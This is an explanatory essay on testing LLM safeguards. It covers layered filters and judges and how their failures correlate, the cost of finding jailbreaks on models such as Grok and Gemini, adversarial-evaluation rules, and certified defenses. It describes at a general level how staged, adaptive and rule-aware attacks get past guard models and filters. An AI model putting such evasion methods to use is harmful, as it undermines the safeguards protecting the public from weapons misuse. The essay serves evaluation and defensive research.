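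Yang also paired one of the judges with a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the rules and the judge together missed 1.3%. The rules improved on the judge more than a second judge did, despite being less accurate, because they missed different actions. Using judges from different companies gave no clear benefit.

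Improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

The evidence doesn't show that rules and judges are independent in general. Yang developed the rules and tuned them on some of the test cases. On a separate set of cases, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, the original rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang's formal test for independence didn't establish it either. Also, nobody was trying to defeat these safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

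### Seven safeguards on two open models

Unlike Yang, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against an attacker who adapts. They put seven safeguards around two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat:

- two filters that look for statistically odd text
- two probes, which read the model's activations at different depths
- a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters
- an added prompt that encourages the model to refuse
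- a voting safeguard, which runs several altered copies of a request and follows the majority response

An automated search tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting its prompts to each safeguard. The researchers repeated each search three times.

Three distinct quantities are easy to confuse: how often two safeguards are vulnerable on the same requests when attacked separately, how often both fail on exactly the same prompt, and how often an attack gets past every safeguard in the stack.

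**Vulnerable requests.** On Vicuna, the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards at all. The requests that succeeded in one run correlated with those that succeeded in another at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards was measurably above that baseline. (The six pairs with the guard model were far below it, because the guard blocked almost everything and left little to correlate.)

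Most of the overlap arose because Vicuna answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. Adjusting for this cut the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. The safeguards still weren't independent, and an attacker benefits from overlapping failures whatever causes them. But a developer can't reliably tell from this experiment which of these designs share a weakness.

An earlier version of the work, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), found positive correlations in all 15 pairs it could measure and argued that the safeguards were linked through the model they all protect. Because of the baseline, the revised study concludes that its measurements don't support that explanation. It also fixes a flaw that let searches against different safeguards follow the same random path and so produce similar results.

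Alotaibi and Ahmed next ran 800 attack prompts from one round of searches through every safeguard. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.0 with each other and with having no safeguard, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the attacks succeeded on almost exactly the same prompts with or without the probe.

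**The whole stack.** The last comparison is the most useful to a developer. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, where the rate without safeguards was 74%. The predicted rate for each combination is the share of requests on which attacks succeeded against each of its safeguards separately.

| Safeguards combined | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the combination | Measured for the combination |
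|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the added prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and the voting safeguard | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack improved on its best member, but by less than predicted. Multiplying the six individual rates would have given a predicted success rate of 14%, but the actual rate was 57%. That calculation is especially bad because it counts the model's own refusals six times.

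Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the attack probably explains much of it too. The joint-failure formula gives the chance that two separate searches both succeed, so it would underestimate the attack's success rate even if the safeguards did nothing. For two runs against the unprotected model, with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that both would succeed on only 67% of requests. Whatever the cause of the gap, the prediction makes the stack look stronger than it is, and a developer has to attack the assembled stack to find out how well it works.

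On Llama 2, all 300 attempts at the attack failed against the full stack of safeguards. Those attempts covered only 100 different requests, so the upper bound on the attack's true success rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how similar the repeated attempts were. This bound doesn't apply to other attacks. Without the guard model, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

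### When the best layer meets a different attack

The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection on Vicuna. Alone, it let through 3% of attacks, almost as few as the seven safeguards together. It refused 26% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 83% for the full stack. A developer might reasonably keep the guard and drop the rest.

But the 3% came from a search that recombines stock sentences. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, the guard, which had looked best of the seven safeguards in the first test, let through 19%. The rewriting attack used about a thirtieth as many trial prompts, so extra effort can't explain its success. Against the other six safeguards, it did much worse than the recombining search, as its smaller budget would suggest.

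The 2% figure for the full stack also comes from the recombining search. Since the stack depended so heavily on the guard, a rewriting attack might well beat the stack more often.

The contrast was even sharper for a text filter, which blocked all 100 prompts that contained a machine-generated string of odd text and none of 100 fluently written ones. A layer's measured failure rate, or the measured correlation between two layers, is specific to the attack used in the test. If one layer were tested against odd text and another against fluent prompts, combining the results would not give the pair's failure rate against either kind of prompt.

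The study also tested only two models, both from 2023 and tiny by current standards, and its attacks were single messages rather than conversations. The results may not carry over to the newest commercial models, to companies' private safeguards or to prompt injection. An automated judge scored most of the replies, but the gap between 3% with the guard and 74% without it is too large for judging errors to explain.

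The method also works worst on the safeguards that matter most, because those that block nearly everything produce too few failures to measure a correlation. On Llama 2, where attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Two runs alone would have given 0.50 and made the comparison look much more conclusive than it was.

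### Attacks aimed at the combination

The joint-failure formula assumes a fixed mix of inputs. An attacker who knows about both layers can look for inputs that get past both, which changes the failure rates and the correlation.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an image classifier protected by three detectors of altered images, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. The attacker could still fool the classifier and avoid all three detectors with alterations too small to notice, though they had to be about 60% larger than with no detectors. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

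A layered defense can fail even when its parts are designed to complement each other. Warren He and colleagues tested a detector that combined two ways of simplifying an image, one meant to remove small changes to many pixels and the other to remove large changes to a few. Its designers had reported over 99% accuracy against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The researchers got past it with every image they tried. For handwritten digits, this took alterations 23% larger than those needed against the stronger part alone. For color photographs, smaller alterations were enough.

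McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar weakness in safeguards for language models. They built a pipeline from open models, with one filter checking requests and another checking replies. On a set of unambiguously harmful requests, the strongest existing attack they tried had a success rate of 0%, even with 40 attempts at each request. When they attacked the pipeline's stages in turn, the success rate rose to 71%. Attacks developed on a different pipeline, without access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

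The filters were set to favor the defender and refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate McKenzie and colleagues consider impractically high for most products. The pipeline still gave partial protection, since the staged attack succeeded less often against it than the older attack did against the same model without filters. These percentages don't measure the strength of any company's own system, which may use better filters.

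## Measuring strength by what a break costs

One safeguard may fail against a message copied from a public forum, while another fails only after specialists have worked on it for a week. Calling both "broken" hides this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Testers can record it by measuring how much time or money it takes to find an attack that works. Safes have long been rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools.

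Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, because someone trying to build a weapon has many questions, and an attack that works on only one of them is of little use.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its experts take to break a system's safeguards. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the system to answer biological misuse requests. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a test that recorded only whether the safeguards broke would have given both systems the same result.

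Davies (2025), one of the testers, called time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. One reason is that luck affects how long a search takes, and AISI gives only one time for each system. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long the search has already lasted. If the two safeguards were equally strong, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600, which makes the figure of 40 too imprecise to rely on.

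The two times also measure slightly different things. The testers already knew about the attack that broke the first system. If the developer had blocked that attack, the search might have taken hours, even with every other safeguard unchanged. But Davies said that AISI's methods have become more sophisticated whenever defenses have, so even a constant search time could mean that safeguards were getting stronger.

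### Strong in one domain, weak in another

Davies also described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have focused most of their safeguard work on biological misuse, and a monitor trained to recognize one kind of misuse may not catch others. AISI adds that a domain with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking requests there inconveniences fewer people.

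A presenter who demonstrates this model with a question about a dangerous virus is testing its best-defended part. The audience will take the refusal as evidence about the whole model, but getting an answer to a different question might have taken a thirtieth of the effort. Davies thinks this helps explain why system cards make models look hard to break while people on social media seem to break them immediately.

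Trying one harmful request from each domain wouldn't necessarily show that some domains are better protected than others. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI sent Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 360 harmful requests without any jailbreak, ten times each. Google's systems blocked nearly all the biology requests before they reached the model, but none of the requests about explosives, nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks. Gemini itself almost always declined to give a harmful answer to those. An audience would have seen requests fail in every domain, without learning that biology had an extra layer of protection that most other domains lacked. When the researchers tried random combinations of jailbreak techniques, they found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology.

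Progress can be just as uneven. An expert on the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. A before-and-after demonstration in biology alone would have shown a real improvement but wrongly suggested that the other domains had improved too.

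Search times also vary between developers, from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models, according to Davies. A more capable model isn't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. How much work the developer puts into safeguards seems to matter most. That work now extends to cybersecurity, where AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

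### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares the flagship models of four developers under the same attacks. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a small sample. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

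Each candidate was first tested on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of those 72 requests (75%). This threshold excludes lucky one-off answers, but it also excludes an attack that works on 50 of the 72 requests, which an attacker might still find useful.

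| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert candidates | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | none found (over $14,000) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found (over $14,000) |

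Gemini gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360 plain requests, even with ten attempts at each, so a demonstration without a jailbreak could hardly distinguish these models.

Expertise made a big difference. About 6% of the random candidates worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's candidates. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Random search was still a good guide to where the weaknesses were, because it succeeded most often in largely the same domains as the expert.

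### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on each model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so finding 63 for Grok cost roughly $3,700 in all. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first:

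expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

They increased the last number when the successful candidates were near-duplicates, because an attacker searching at random takes longer to find a success when all the successes share one idea. They also assumed that the attacker would want to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, which takes about 103 attempts. A sensible attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms only the promising ones.

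| Way of estimating the cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| Cost of the first jailbreak in a domain, with quick screening | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Cost of the first jailbreak in a domain, without screening | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

(The ranges cover the four domains other than biology, where random search found nothing.)

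The models rank the same way however the cost is calculated, but the domains may not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four domains to break in the estimate with quick screening, at $206. The announcement also states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. This is wrong according to FAR.AI's own results, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

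These figures cover only what the developers charge for running their models. They leave out the expert's time and the work of building FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

### The $14,000 floor

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, there is no cost to report, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate a minimum. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the share of working candidates in the pool is probably below 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives the minimum, which the researchers put at about $14,200.

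They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. Strictly, the bound applies to the average cost across attackers. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one within 333 tries and so spending less than the bound.

The floor also depends on how many candidates the tester tried. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 random candidates and found nothing, the floor would have roughly doubled without any change to the safeguards. The floor is the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which random search failed, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of them is better defended. The sum isn't reassuring either, because an organized group planning a serious attack could afford it.

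More importantly, the floor applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tested. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

AISI's tests suggest how much this omission matters. Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, far below FAR.AI's floor for the same model. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks before launch and FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6 can probably be broken for less than $14,000.

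FAR.AI tested only conversations, not agents that carry out tasks, and its judge missed about a quarter of real breaches, so there may be more jailbreaks than FAR.AI counted. Newer models have also come out since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers them, but it reports the chance of a break in one attempt. For chemical misuse in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into a price because they don't show how long it would take to find an attack that works reliably.

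### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wired that the leaderboard "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". His reason was that not all jailbreaks are equally severe.

The price of a jailbreak alone doesn't show how serious it is. A jailbreak that costs $50 and reveals what is already in a textbook is less worrying than one that costs $5,000 and helps an expert build a weapon. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that accounts for this difference. It scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the others don't matter. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell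 software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner can. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system in November 2026.

FAR.AI's jailbreaks would probably score high for breadth, since each worked on most requests in at least one domain, and for ease of discovery, since most techniques were adapted from public sources. Their score on the first question is unknown, because FAR.AI checked whether the answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. Shah's objection is therefore a fair reason not to treat the number of jailbreaks as a measure of danger. It is a much weaker explanation for why the same test found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none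 for Claude Fable 5.

Another question is who should judge severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks reported to them, but Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both sides have a stake in this dispute.

### Should testers assume a realistic attacker?

A broader objection to most of the tests in the last few sections is that real attackers are rarely experts with unlimited time. It applies to the tests by Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attacker very generous resources. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists did. Developers also watch for misuse. OpenAI looks for it after conversations have ended and puts tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI gives its aim for that model as "making malicious use at scale harder", a more modest goal than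 stopping every attacker. On this view, a safeguard that a specialist can break in seven hours may still stop nearly everyone who would try.

FAR.AI's figures suggest that a stronger filter gives a model's developer more chances to catch an attacker who is searching for a way past it. FAR.AI tested about 16 random candidates for each universal jailbreak it found in Grok, and sent at least 40 harmful requests with each candidate. An attacker who copied this method would send more than 600 harmful requests per jailbreak, and any of them could draw the developer's attention. Against a model at the floor, testing 333 candidates would take more than 13,000 requests. An estimate that counts only computing costs leaves out this risk of being caught.

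How reassuring this is depends on the harm. A safeguard that stops 99% of the thousands of people who might run petty scams prevents most of the damage, but when a single success could start an epidemic, the most skilled attacker matters far more than the typical one.

Critics of the realistic-attacker argument also point out that only the first attacker has to do the search. Seven hours of expert work shared among 1,000 people comes to 25 seconds each, and the people who copy the result need no particular skill. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dangerous groups do share such methods. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Cambridge research that found the terrorist group Boko Haram training its cells to jailbreak language models. When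 a jailbreak is widely shared, the developer is more likely to learn of it and can then block it, but the developer of an open-weight model like DeepSeek's can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can also switch to Grok, or to an open model with weaker protection. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested one such alternative in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under one reusable attack. For many purposes, then, the relevant cost is that of breaking the weakest model that can do the job.

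If only the most advanced models can help with a particular attack, and all of them are well defended, an attacker gains nothing by switching to another model until weaker-defended models catch up. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and companies time to prepare. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading proprietary ones, so the buffer may be short.

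Finally, automation is making jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique broke a safeguard that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing, so an estimate based on human hours can become outdated even if the safeguard doesn't change. Developers can also automate their searches, with far larger budgets. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to keep searching after launch. At even $1 per GPU hour, that search would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's floor, but AISI's experts still found jailbreaks that OpenAI had to fix.

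## Applying the rules of adversarial machine learning to guardrail claims

Researchers first made most of these testing mistakes on image classifiers, and some of the people who exposed the mistakes then wrote guidance on avoiding them. The guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common flaws, with each item included because following it would have exposed a mistake in several published tests. They also warn against relying on the checklist, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and the adversarial training method that survived the 2018 attacks doesn't satisfy them all. Five of the rules matter most for claims about guardrails.

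### State the threat model first

A written threat model keeps a defender from explaining away a successful attack afterwards. It must also specify what the defender is keeping secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A new random number for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

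A filter that relies on a hidden list of banned phrases is weak because attackers can discover the phrases by trying them, and the developer can't quickly write a good new list.

### Attack the finished defense

Testers sometimes build their attacks against the undefended model and then try them on the defended one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how misleading this can be. They tested four defenses on the open model Llama 3 8B, a filter for statistically odd text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. They then ran an automated search for 20 tokens that would get the model to comply when added to a harmful request.

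When the search used the undefended model, the resulting attacks beat each defense on at most 2% of 50 requests. When it worked through the complete defended system, it succeeded on all 50 requests against all four defenses. (The judge counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of those replies may have been harmless.)

Chen and colleagues also found that small errors could make the odd-text filter look strong. In a short search, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when it targeted the filter and model together, but only 8% when it targeted the model alone. The rate also fell to 9% if the software split the text into tokens differently in the search than in the final test, which a single extra space can cause.

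Beyer and colleagues found that a standard attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on settings that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate dropped to 47% without the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Mistakes in running an attack usually weaken it and so make the defense look better than it is.

### Check that stronger attackers do better

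An attacker with more time or better access can do anything a weaker attacker can. So if more resources don't raise the success rate, or even lower it, the attack is probably not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as random guessing that succeeds where a directed search failed.

Another sign of a broken attack is a success rate below 100% even with no limits on the attacker. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the full range of brightness can turn any picture plain gray. No classifier can do better than guess on a gray picture, so if one does better in a test that allows changes this large, the attack is broken.

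The simplest check on a guardrail is to switch it off and run the same attack again. If the attack also fails on the unguarded model, its failure against the guardrail is not evidence that the guardrail works. Testers can also check a new attack by trying it on a defense that others have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the length of the search. If that raises the success rate, the original search stopped too early. The success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack rose from 88% to 99.3% when they extended the attack from 100 steps to as many as 500. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon also stopped too early by this standard, because the attackers broke many more scenarios between the 150th try and the last.

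### Let other people test the defense

Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the 2018 image defenses took Athalye's team five times as long as testing them. Few critics will go to that much trouble, so mistakes can easily go unnoticed. Researchers should therefore release their code, the exact model they tested, and a simple command that runs the whole defense on one input.

Once someone finds a better attack on a defense, the old result is wrong and others should stop citing it. If its designers reported 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduces that to 80%, the correct figure is 80%.

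A company selling a guardrail may reasonably object that publishing it would give attackers something to practice on. The risk is greater if the company can't fix new weaknesses quickly. The company can still give trusted outsiders private access, and it should expect readers to have less confidence in a claim that only its own staff have checked.

### Take the best attack for each input

Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 100 harmful requests, and each attack works on a different half:

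| Attack | Requests 1 to 50 | Requests 51 to 100 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all succeed | all fail | 50% |
| B | all fail | all succeed | 50% |
| Whichever works better on each request | all succeed | all succeed | 100% |

If attack A gets past a guardrail on 50 of 100 requests and attack B gets past it on the other 50, a tester who reports only the best single attack will report a 50% success rate. But an attacker who tries B whenever A fails will succeed on all 100.

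The worst-case share takes the result of the best attack for each request and then averages over the requests. Many testers instead average each attack's results over all requests and then take the highest average, which can never exceed the worst-case share and is often much lower.

Readers can't work out how many requests at least one attack succeeds on from each attack's separate success rate. If attacks A and B each work on 50 of 100 requests, the combined rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how much those requests overlap. Testers should therefore publish the result of each attack on each request, so that someone who later invents attack C can add its results without repeating the earlier work. Testers should also count the attempts used by all the attacks together, because an attacker who tries A and then B has made two attempts.

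This rule also settles a common argument, where one defense does better against attack A and another does better against attack B. If attackers can use either attack, the better defense is the one with fewer requests that at least one of the attacks can break.

### What changes with language models

All five rules still make sense for chatbots and agents, but they are harder to follow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that adversarial machine learning as a whole became harder when it moved from image classifiers to language models. Nicholas Carlini, who was lead author on the 2019 guide, is a co-author.

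**Researchers have not agreed on which inputs a jailbreak test should allow.** In many image tests, the attacker could change each color value by at most a small, fixed amount. This limit was artificial, but it let researchers compare defenses under the same conditions. A jailbreak can be any text. Defining a jailbreak as "any message that produces harmful text" is too broad, because it would include asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker had typed in.

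The worst-case formula therefore takes a maximum over a set that nobody has defined. Testers can instead limit the attacker's resources, for example to 40 hours or 10,000 messages. I think this is the best substitute available, but it is looser than a limit on pixels because two people with 40 hours each may try completely different things.

**Success is hard to define.** Anyone can see that a classifier has mislabeled a panda, but even experts may disagree about whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer uses the tester's judge as an output filter. The filter blocks every reply the judge would flag, so the test finds no breaches, however many harmful replies the judge misses. A test's judge should therefore differ from the guardrail, and people should check some of its verdicts.

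Choosing clearer goals also helps. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that nearly all developers consider harmful, and measuring how hard it is to make a model depart from its developer's intentions. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) recommends testing against a product's own safety specification instead of abstract ethical principles. With the mathematics tutor, for example, a teacher can check whether a reply gives away the final answer without needing a theory of harm.

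Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than altered images. A classifier has to label every image correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior and can refuse when in doubt. But a chatbot that refuses too readily will turn away many harmless requests.

For image classifiers, automated attacks consistently found the worst cases and outperformed people. For language models, Rando and colleagues found that people still did better, often by using tricks such as personas and long conversations that are hard to express as a formula. A failed automated attack on a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed one on an image classifier.

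At least one of the old warning signs is also less reliable for text attacks. If an attack on an image classifier works better without gradients, the defense is probably obfuscating them. But gradients are a poor guide to choosing words. When Chen and colleagues put gradients back into their text attack, its success rate fell from 88% to 43%, so a tester can't assume the gradient-based attack is the stronger one.

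Testers can respond by using both skilled people and programs. The gap between the two has narrowed since Rando and colleagues wrote. Now that AISI has automated the search for universal jailbreaks, a tester who used only people would miss attacks too.

Training a model against one kind of attack can make it seem safer than it is. Beyer and colleagues describe a model called R2D2, which its designers trained to resist an attack that tries to make the model begin its response with a particular phrase. R2D2 did well against other attacks that aimed for the same phrase, but an attack in which a language model rewrites the request still succeeded.

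Companies sometimes update closed models and their filters without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system. When a jailbreak stops working, outsiders often can't tell whether the company fixed a general weakness or blocked one phrase.

Developers could solve much of this by keeping a frozen copy of each version, including its guardrails, and letting outside evaluators test it. OpenAI's work with the UK institute shows that such access is practical. The results would apply only to the frozen version, so the developer would have to test again after an update.

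Beyer and colleagues acknowledge an argument against being too strict. Machine learning has often advanced despite flawed tests, and small, cheap experiments let researchers with little money try more ideas. That is a good reason to tolerate rough tests when researchers are deciding which ideas to pursue, but not when a company is telling the public that a product is safe.

### Proof instead of testing

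A mathematical proof that no allowed attack can succeed would make the testers' skill irrelevant. For language models, the main method for producing such proofs is randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a message and runs a detector on each. It blocks the message if the detector flags more than a set share of the copies.

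Chen and colleagues analyze a version that hides each token with probability β. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful request. In a share β^d of the copies, the system happens to hide all d of those tokens, so the attacker's changes make no difference. At worst, the attack fools the detector on every other copy. If the detector flagged a share p of the copies before the attack, the share it flags afterwards is therefore at least:

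p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1, the system hides any two given tokens together in 1% of copies. If the detector originally flagged 99.5% of copies, it must still flag at least 99.5% − 99%, or 0.5%, after an attacker changes two tokens. If the attacker changes three tokens, the system hides all of them in only 0.1% of copies, and the formula guarantees nothing.

A guarantee of 0.5% is useful only if the system blocks messages on very slight evidence. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so about one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough to block a message. When they raised it to 10% in a smaller comparison, the average number of changes they could guarantee against fell to zero. A low threshold also takes a lot of computation to apply, because by the rule of three, a system would need to check about 65,000 copies of a message to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy at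 that rate.

The researchers estimated p using a million copies of each of 50 harmful prompts, or 50 million runs for each detector and smoothing method. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the resulting certificates covered changes to about two tokens on average. The researchers estimated that changing about three well-chosen tokens would usually make the request harmless, so certificates of this kind could hardly cover larger changes on these short prompts.

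This is a real guarantee, but it covers very little, since a role-play jailbreak may add hundreds of words to a request. The certificates also apply only to the 50 prompts in the study. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs about image classifiers have the same limitation, because they cover a specific set of examples and developers care about all the others.

### When a proof's assumption fails

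Some defenses offer wider guarantees by assuming something about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes one such defense, SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and goes with the majority result. It assumes that machine-generated attack strings are fragile, so a few changed characters will usually break them.

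SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attack string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small open models and found that success declines gradually instead. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random changes was roughly:

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 4% after six changes and never less than 1.3%, however many characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose the weaker assumption that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, they say ten copies are typically enough to guarantee that the defense works at least 95% of the time.

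The new assumption is more realistic, but the calculation still treats the copies as independent, and the estimate of ε comes from an average over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives in 5% of its copies, in which case an attack will almost never survive in a majority of ten. It could also mean that 5% of attacks survive in all their copies and the rest in none, and voting won't stop the attacks that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail for some attacks.

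Erase-and-Check, another certified defense, is designed for attacks that add a string to the end of a harmful request. It deletes tokens from the end, up to a set limit, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the added string is no longer than the limit, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defense detects the attack at least as often as the filter detects the original request.

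Neither assumption fits a jailbreak written in fluent English, where the attack depends on the whole story. Changing a few letters doesn't alter the story's meaning, and deleting the ending doesn't uncover a plain request. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check on such prompts, using six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with Erase-and-Check. The Erase-and-Check rate was the same whether the defense could delete a tenth of the prompt or half of it.

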